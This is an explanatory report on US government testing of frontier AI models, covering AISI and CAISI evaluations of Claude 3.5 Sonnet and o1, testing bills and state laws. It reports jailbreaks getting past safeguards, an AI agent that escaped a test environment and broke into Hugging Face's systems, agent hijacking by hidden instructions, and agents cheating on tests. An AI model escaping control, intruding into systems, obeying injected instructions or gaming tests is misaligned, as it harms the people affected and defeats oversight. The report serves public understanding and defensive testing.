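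In biology, AISI tested Sonnet with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public collection. Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts at interpreting figures, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and planning DNA cloning, and about as well at reading tables. It slightly outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when AISI gave it software tools. The British institute did not publish its own biology findings.

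The safeguard results were worse. Known "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) routinely got past the safeguards both institutes tested. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* adds that earlier research found the same weakness in other companies' models.

In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy described both sets of results as alarming. That seems right for the safeguards but too strong for the biology results. AISI tested the model on ordinary research, not on its knowledge of biological weapons, so the scores were fairly weak evidence of danger. Weak safeguards also matter less on a model that can't do much harm, though a company that can't fix them on this model may not be able to fix them on the next.

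Anthropic received the findings before it released Sonnet, and NIST reports no change that the company made in response. This is a clear example of a tester with no say over release. A regulator might also have allowed the release, since rival models had the same weakness, but it would have had to make and defend that decision.

The testers warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They had access for only a short time, tested for a narrow set of dangers, and expected users to find better techniques than theirs. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user with more money might have got more out of the model. They had tuned their agent software for the two Sonnet models, which may have skewed the comparisons in Sonnet's favor.

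### What they found in o1

The o1 test covered the same areas except safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* concludes that o1 performed roughly as well as the comparison models, except in cryptography. It solved every public hacking challenge that any of the others solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. The margin of error was about eight percentage points either way, so o1's ten-point lead might partly reflect which challenges happened to be in the collection.

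This time other agencies helped AISI. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

AISI had also improved one of its methods in the intervening month. Multiple-choice questions let a model eliminate wrong answers without understanding the right one, so AISI rewrote 200 of the DNA and protein questions without the choices. o1 and most other models generally scored lower on the rewritten questions. Some of o1's errors were tiny, such as giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 when the answer was 379.

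The British results show how unreliable small tests can be. Sonnet scored 36% on the apprentice-level hacking tasks in November and 46% in December, when the set had 13 tasks instead of 14. The technical report on o1, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives o1's score at that level as 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results. NIST's own account also gives 36%, so the higher figure is probably a mistake.

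A bigger problem was that OpenAI supplied an early version of o1, which lacked some of the protections of the public release and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but they thought a better-optimised version might have scored higher on many tests. Its poor result in software engineering may therefore reflect these faults more than a lack of ability. The British testers said they had too little time to estimate the upper limit of the model's hacking skill. Only two of their tasks were at expert level, and none was at the level of a government's hackers.

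The public got the findings late in both cases, four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published on launch day, mentioned the two governments' tests but left out the results.

### Guidance on misuse, and the TRAINS taskforce

AISI also wrote advice for developers who would never send it a model. In July 2024 it published the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models. It published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the second draft as a set of voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and reducing risks to public safety and national security.

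More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft. The software industry association SIIA argued that the draft went further than the science supported, and wanted AISI to label practices as "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance. The second draft added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on hacking, and on chemical and biological dangers. It also had more on open models, whose developers can't monitor users. The AI Alliance, which had also sent detailed comments, said that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

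The new draft put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what people can already do without it. If a search engine gives the same instructions just as quickly, the model's marginal risk is low even though the instructions are dangerous. This approach sensibly avoids blaming AI for information that is already available, and the joint tests used comparison models for a similar reason. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If every developer compares its new model with the most recent one released by anyone, each increase in danger may look small while the total becomes large.

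The second activity was an attempt to organise the government's own expertise. On 20 November 2024, the day after the Sonnet results came out, AISI launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
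- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

AISI chaired the taskforce, and its members were to contribute specialists and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint red-teaming and risk assessments. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI had called for this kind of cooperation across government.

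The TRAINS taskforce was a fairly inexpensive way to address the objection about AISI's budget, because the expensive laboratories belonged to other departments. It also gave those departments a reason to want AISI to survive. The taskforce continued after the Biden administration ended, and by May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies.

### The attempt to put the institute into law

A new administration could abolish what the Biden administration had set up. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, and MeriTalk reported that AISI's future was in doubt unless Congress authorised it. Two bills would have authorised the institute.

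| | Senate bill, S. 4178 | House bill, H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Advancement and Reliability Act |
| Lead sponsors | Maria Cantwell (Democrat), Todd Young (Republican) | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Ted Lieu (Democrat) |
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Committee approval | 31 July 2024, by voice vote | 11 September 2024, by voice vote |
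| Funding | No figure | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Special appointments | Up to 30, until 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
| Testbeds at national laboratories | Yes | No |
| Enforcement powers | None | None |

The testbed (a facility for running tests) in the Senate bill would have included a voluntary programme for companies that sell foundation models. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the House bill was more "stripped down". Lofgren supported its policies but disliked its new name, which she thought would confuse people at home and abroad.

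The companies that AISI would test were among the strongest supporters. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill, and Amazon signed the July letter organised by ARI, an advocacy group, and ITI, a technology trade association. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Cohere and Scale AI as backers of the House version, along with the Center for AI Policy, which had strongly criticised Anthropic's safeguards. Industry and its critics could agree on a body that tested models without issuing orders.

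Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, saw this agreement as a warning sign. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he argued that large companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud a new bureaucracy that protects them from competition. He called the dangers "theoretical", predicted that heavy regulation would give China the lead, and preferred narrow laws against specific harms such as fake sexual images of real people.

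Regulatory capture is a serious objection to licensing but a much weaker one to these bills. Cantwell told the committee that her bill contained no new requirement for companies, according to a transcript on Dailymotion, and a start-up loses little when a rival volunteers for a test. Cruz had a better point about where the tests might lead when he complained that Biden had asked NIST to guide the development of standards "by which to regulate AI". Many supporters did hope that better measurement would make good rules possible, so opponents of the rules had a reason to oppose the measurement too.

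Cruz filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the whole bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). The replacement failed, but the committee accepted other amendments, including one against federal guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". Several Republicans disagreed with him about the institute, including Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, who co-sponsored the bill.

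In October ITI and ARI (2024) urged the leaders of both chambers to authorise the institute before the Congress ended. After the election, supporters tried to attach a version of the authorisation to the annual defence bill. Republicans were the most optimistic that this would succeed, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. But the bill's final text, which appeared on 7 December, contained few AI measures. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had been working on a package, but Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that it did not materialise. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) attributed the failure of several AI measures to a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, who saw the bills as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation.

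Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025, so AISI had no statute of its own when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January. The Senate sponsors later reintroduced their bill, this time to authorise CAISI.

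## The case for requiring tests by law, in federal bills and state statutes

The two 2024 bills that would have written AISI into law let every company refuse a test. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing two years earlier, introduced a bill that would make testing mandatory. Several other members of Congress followed with their own plans in 2026, and none had become law by early December. Meanwhile, three states have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires developers to hand a model to the government for testing.

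### Why supporters want a legal duty

Developers have the most reason to cut a test short when a rival is about to release something better, and the models they rush out then may be the most capable anyone has built. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, on Anthropic's caution about a new model: "I'm not sure every AI company would have been this responsible". A legal duty to test would apply to every company, so a careful one would no longer fall behind a careless rival by testing, though both might still rush the test.

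Companies can also drop voluntary arrangements, and a president can end a duty that rests only on an executive order, as Trump did in January 2025. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted binding government standards and independent evaluations and audits of the models. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it, and it covers developers who made no voluntary commitment. However, an administration that dislikes a testing law can still leave the testers without money or staff.

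The third argument is that a well-run company might test less than the public would want because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a start-up worth $10 billion can halve the chance of a disaster, from 0.1% to 0.05%, by delaying a release for testing, at a cost of $20 million. If the disaster would cost the public $100 billion, the delay is worth 0.0005 × $100 billion, or $50 million, to everyone together. But the owners can lose only $10 billion, so the delay is worth only 0.0005 × $10 billion, or $5 million, to them, and they would rationally skip the test. The threat of lawsuits doesn't solve this, since a court can't collect more than the company has. The numbers are invented, and the argument is weaker for a company like Google, which could pay for a much larger disaster.

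### How the breaches of summer 2026 moved Congress

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was a combination of OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, that had escaped from a test environment, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Within days Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a House bill requiring the most powerful models to have an off switch. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, and companies that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day. In September a resigning Anthropic researcher warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described the warning as a jolt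 to lawmakers. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their own bill.

The breaches are an awkward example for supporters of pre-release testing. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. A law that applied only at release would have taken effect too late to prevent it, and more testing of this kind could cause more escapes if done carelessly. The incident supports rules on how companies test and use models internally at least as much as it supports a test before release. Some of the legislation also came before the breaches. In June, a House Republican proposed requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

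### What opponents say

Some opponents of testing mandates reject federal rules for AI almost entirely, while others would accept a light federal rule if it replaced state laws.

One objection is that the tests aren't ready. The software association SIIA complained in 2024 that even AISI's voluntary guidance went beyond the science. Poor tests could do more harm if the law requires them, because a company that passes may treat the official result as permission to stop looking for problems. The bills mostly avoid writing particular tests into law, which answers part of the objection. The objection is stronger against plans that require models to meet a standard before release, since a bad standard would then block harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

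**Delay would help China.** House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). President Trump went further in a post that September, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and writing that President Xi would do nothing to stand in AI's way. The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. One of Warner's bills would require access 21 days before release, which is shorter than the 30 days that Trump's own June order allows for voluntary access. A company could also run its own final checks during those three weeks. An open-ended audit before each release could take much longer.

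Another worry about China is that mandated testing could expose model weights to theft. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Warner's 21-day bill would both let officials obtain the weights, which the 2023 reporting duty did not allow. Every extra copy gives foreign spies another target, and stolen weights would help a rival more than a short delay would.

One argument for a federal standard is that companies would otherwise face different AI rules in each state. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended a proposal to block state AI laws by saying it would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", according to StateScoop. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork". This argument supports a single federal rule, whether strict or lenient. It is somewhat exaggerated for frontier models,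 because the few states that have legislated on them chose similar requirements.

Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) objects that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would turn the Energy Department from a tester into a regulator. The bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but the article argues that compulsory disclosure with a penalty already amounts to regulation and "would be certain to morph" into a more active kind. "Certain" is too strong, but the worry is reasonable, since the bill requires the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight.

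**Audits would be intrusive.** NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a House draft of June 2026, according to a Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax. Auditors would need to see internal records and talk to staff, which costs money and exposes secrets, but an audit without that access would probably be worth little.

**Open models can't comply in the same way.** A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw it after a bad test, as a company running a model on its own servers can. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, an open release counts as deployment, and a person who "substantially modifies" a covered model counts as a developer. A university group that heavily adapted a large downloaded model could therefore have to join the federal programme or face the same minimum fine as Google. Supporters can answer that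 irreversible releases most need testing beforehand. That seems right for the first publication of a very capable model, but it is a poor reason to treat everyone who later adapts the model like a frontier company.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), numbered S. 2938, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would work roughly like this:

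1. A developer comes under the law when it takes steps to start a training run above the threshold, well before it has anything to release.
2. On request, it gives the department the model's code, weights and training data, along with details of how it trained the model.
3. The department offers classified tests, including attacks by red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. Outside testers take part where feasible.
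4. The developer gets a formal report on the risks and on the safety measures the department evaluated.
5. The developer may release the model if it has taken part in the programme and supplied what the department asked for.

The bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated could legally release a model even after an alarming report. Anyone who refused to take part, or deployed a model without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and a court could set a higher figure. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, which would ruin a small developer, though the largest could probably afford it.

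Hawley called the bill "pretty modest". It gives officials little power to act on a bad result, but it lets them demand a lot from developers and requires them to look for a wide range of harms. The tests are meant to collect data on models that escape control, deceive their operators or help foreign adversaries, and also on "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. A red team can try to make a model write malware, but nobody has a comparable test for how a model will affect the labor market, and a laboratory is an unlikely place to find out.

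The bill has other gaps. The duty to take part has no start date, so a company could be obliged to join a programme that did not yet exist. Chemical Facility Security News points out that the bill provides no new money. If the department fell behind, a company that had supplied everything on request could release an untested model and argue that it was already complying. An official might instead treat the model as barred until testing finished. The bill doesn't settle which view is right, and this matters more to a developer than the size of the fine.

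Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards and licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The sponsors planned to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules, which is sensible if one is open to such rules. Critics who fear licensing can fairly say that the bill is a step towards it.

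The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender noted that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and that Johnson had signalled the House would not act before its six-week recess.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

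In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put more weight on outside checks of AI companies than on government tests of their models. Their discussion draft of 4 June 2026, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they look for and handle catastrophic risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that they would need a form of third-party audit and could not retaliate against whistleblowers. Violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day.

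The draft would also have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "generational mistake". According to DLA Piper, the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours.

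In July the two sponsors introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains. This was the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and gives heavier duties to bigger companies:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it releases it, including the results of its own assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning of it.
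- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years, must also publish a framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it did.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must in addition hire an independent verification organisation that holds a licence from Commerce. These verifiers judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and they report to the company and the government together at least every six months.

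An auditor could give a clean report to a company that followed a weak framework, whereas a verifier would have to report that the framework was weak. The bill also requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The September accord has no comparable rule. Companies would still choose and pay their verifiers under the bill, but a lenient verifier would risk losing its business.

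The standard verifiers would apply is more debatable. Under it, a model's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 billion disaster is an expected loss of $5 billion, so a model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass easily. The standard therefore allows more danger the more useful a model is. Economists might defend this, but many people would want some limit on the chance of disaster, whatever the benefits.

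FRONTIER would cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach better than a rule about releases, because its audit and verification duties apply to models that companies use internally. Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of critical incident require no actual harm. A developer would have to report a model that escaped its control even if it did no damage. The commentary adds that officials would learn a lot but could act only on large events. Hashim and colleagues nonetheless count FRONTIER among the bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

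Under the size thresholds, a laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI but sold nothing would escape the audits, because a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending figures to count as large. Yet outsiders know least about a company that keeps its best model to itself. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so closing this gap would require a new law.

Verification would also start slowly. If the bill became law in January 2027, Commerce would have until about July to write the rules for licensing verifiers. If it licensed the first one that October, very large developers would have until October 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until spring 2029. Models may be far more capable by then, though building a profession of independent verifiers would take time by any other route too.

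### Warner's two bills

In July, Senator Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5061, in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require providers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency's AI Security Center access to each model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding described this as the first federal mandate for pre-release access to frontier models.

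Strictly, the bill mandates access rather than testing, although Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, called it mandatory government testing. As King & Spalding note, the provider doesn't have to delay release until the agency finishes, or fix what the agency finds. Officials would offer guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". The release decision would therefore remain entirely with the company. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could also use a federal test facility to see how a new model affected their systems before its release, which could help them even if the developer changed nothing.

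The bill covers models that perform well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A new board at NIST would develop the evaluations used to determine which models are covered. Its members would come from several agencies and include outside experts, some from AI companies. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power, though it is harder to apply in advance.

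The fine for failing to give access on time would be at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's guidance. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. This grace period would be of little use to the developer of an open model. The bill also requires the agency to use computing resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked 18 months earlier.

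A second Warner bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. On 29 September, the day the six companies signed the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). A single objection defeats such a request, so the outcome is little evidence of how the other 99 senators would have voted. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat who backed the request, wanted rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

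### Voluntary standards, Cantwell's framework and the Senate talks

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell took the least strict approach with S. 3952, which would establish CAISI, AISI's successor, in law and direct it to write voluntary testing standards. By October 2026, Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted much stricter rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* sets out her view that covered models should not be released until an independent audit confirms they meet federal standards. NIST would write the standards, including specialised ones for open models.

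Cantwell's framework would require an audit before release, which is closer to preclearance than anything in the Hawley–Blumenthal or Warner bills, although an auditor rather than an official would do the checking. Both government and independent testers would examine models continuously. A committee aide told Roll Call, in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security specialists, while an outside group could test whether agents deceive their operators. That is a sensible division of labour. But the framework is a set of principles without legislative text, and the aide said that enforcement, including whether penalties would be civil or criminal, was still to be decided. Nobody has yet had to specify how long an audit may take, which makes the requirement easier to propose.

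Cruz, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune were meanwhile negotiating a bill that Gold's sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, reports that negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would not require any particular test, but a company would find it difficult to provide such proof without test results. Stan reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state laws.

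By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Semafor, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | When | Who may stop a release | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
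|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Energy Department, with outside testers where feasible | Before deployment; no fixed period | Nobody because of a bad result; release is illegal without taking part | At least $1 million a day | In committee |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | The company, with a third-party audit | Framework and audit duties continue after release | The company | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft |
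| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | The company; a yearly auditor; licensed verifiers for the very largest | Company's own report by release; verifiers at least every six months | The company, with a government power to block dangerous models | Up to $1 million a day per violation | Introduced, not law |
| Warner, S. 5061 | National Security Agency | Access at least 21 days before release | The company | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced, not law |
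| Young–Cantwell, S. 3952 | Whoever chooses to use CAISI's standards | No set time | The company | None for ignoring the voluntary standards | Introduced, not law |
| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Government and independent experts | Continuously, with an audit before release | The auditor, by not confirming compliance | Undecided | Principles only |

The SAFE and MONITOR proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compared with FRONTIER, are stricter than most of these.

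### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
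| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Undergo a yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Submit models for government testing | No | No | No |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. California also protects whistleblowers. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

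These duties produce different information. Suppose a company has trained a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, and hasn't noticed. The public could read in its published framework how the company says it looks for such dangers. Officials would learn from an incident report that something had already gone wrong, perhaps that a thief had copied the weights. An auditor would find out whether the company followed its framework. Only a test of the model itself could reveal the dangerous ability before anyone used it, and no state requires the company to let the government or an outsider run one.

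The laws do put some indirect pressure on companies to test. A company that promises in its framework to run a biology evaluation before every release must do so or risk breaking the law. But the company chooses what to promise, and lawyers will usually prefer vague promises because they are harder to break. Illinois's auditors will face the same problem from 2028, because they can't check that a company ran a test it never promised to run.

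The three state laws don't yet amount to the chaos that Lutnick described. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compared them with the June House draft and found that the draft's framework requirements closely tracked theirs. A company can comply with all the incident-reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. The patchwork would become a bigger problem if one state required a month of testing before release and another required a different test.

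The June draft would have prevented some of that. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. But the draft did not require government testing, and for three years it would have overridden state laws on developing models, but not those on their use and deployment. To require tests before release, a state would have had to persuade a court that it was regulating deployment.

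## What survived when the institute was renamed CAISI

By late January 2025, no statute or executive order backed the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). It was still part of NIST, with about $10 million a year and voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Any administration could change or end these arrangements without asking Congress, so the next two years were a fairly good test of whether testing by agreement can last without a law.

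Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, stepped down in February, and its staff were reportedly absent from that month's international AI summit in Paris, according to Evotek's *Trump Admin Rebrands AI Safety Institute, Drops ‘Safety’ Focus*. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Many people expected the administration to close the institute or starve it of resources, but it did neither and renamed the institute in June.

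### Lutnick's reasons and the new mandate

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint fits AISI poorly, since AISI could not regulate anyone and had published only voluntary guidance. Lutnick was probably thinking of Biden's AI policy as a whole.

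The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and gives it six tasks:

1. write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards;
2. make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological dangers and chemical weapons;
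3. compare American and adversary systems, and track the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
4. look for security flaws, backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
5. develop and run tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
6. oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

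AISI had already been writing guidelines, making agreements and working with other agencies. The tasks concerning foreign rivals and foreign regulators were a bigger change, because they gave an organization that tests AI models an interest in the results. Slides that NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee in March make this fairly explicit, since they list shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI as one of CAISI's focus areas. A finding that a Chinese model is better or cheaper than an American one would make that task harder.

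The phrase "demonstrable risks" also narrowed the mandate, at least on paper. *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*, on techyes.pages.dev, points out that AISI's last draft guidelines had covered images of child sexual abuse as well as threats to national security. A preference for demonstrable risks keeps a small staff from investigating every fear reported in the press, but someone usually has to look for a new danger before anyone can demonstrate it.

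### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 policy actions. NIST counts more than 25 that name it directly. According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing, CAISI should lead the evaluation of national security risks from frontier models under the plan. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, as well as the radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons that Lutnick's examples had left out.

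The plan also recommends that CAISI and two research funders prioritise work on understanding how AI systems reach their answers, keeping them under human control, and making them resistant to attack. Under the plan, CAISI should also help strengthen the federal response to AI incidents, write security standards for data centres, and gather intelligence on foreign AI projects. CAISI's budget is small for this much work and would pay for only a handful of the researchers that AI companies compete to hire.

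Some of the plan's other instructions to NIST are political. The plan calls on the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It also calls on NIST to research whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate".

On testing, though, the plan is close to what AISI's supporters had wanted. The committee notes that the plan's recommendations on evaluation match the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, a 2024 House bill that would have established a similar centre in law. The Trump administration had adopted much of the bill's programme by executive decision, so it could drop the programme the same way.

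### AISI and CAISI compared

| | AISI, up to January 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Measure AI safety, evaluate models, advise on reducing risks | The same kinds of work, plus serving as industry's contact and promoting American AI and standards |
| Risk areas | Biology, chemistry, nuclear security, hacking, infrastructure; abuse images in draft guidance | Hacking, biology and chemistry first; foreign backdoors and influence; later, AI agents that escape control |
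| Developers with announced agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Budget | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly from February 2024 | No permanent director since July 2026 |
| TRAINS, the interagency testing taskforce | Chaired by AISI | Chaired by CAISI, with the same founding agencies still in it |
| Guidance | Two drafts on preventing misuse | Drafts on benchmarks and on help to amateurs; papers on statistics and monitoring; advice on incidents |
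| Published model tests | Two American models | Mainly Chinese models |
| Place in government | Inside NIST, with no statute | Inside NIST, with no statute; staff reportedly answer informally to the White House |

The technical work has continued with little interruption. In January 2025, while it was still called AISI, the institute published research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might open a message that tells it to forward the user's passwords. By March 2026, CAISI had built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and used it to test how easily attackers could hijack different models.

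CAISI also built a system that searches for attacks automatically. It tries many attacks, keeps and varies the most successful, and repeats. CAISI uses it to measure how much effort it takes to break a model. NIST explains that ordinary security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are, because real attackers adapt when an attack fails. CAISI has also studied how agents cheat on tests to get higher scores.

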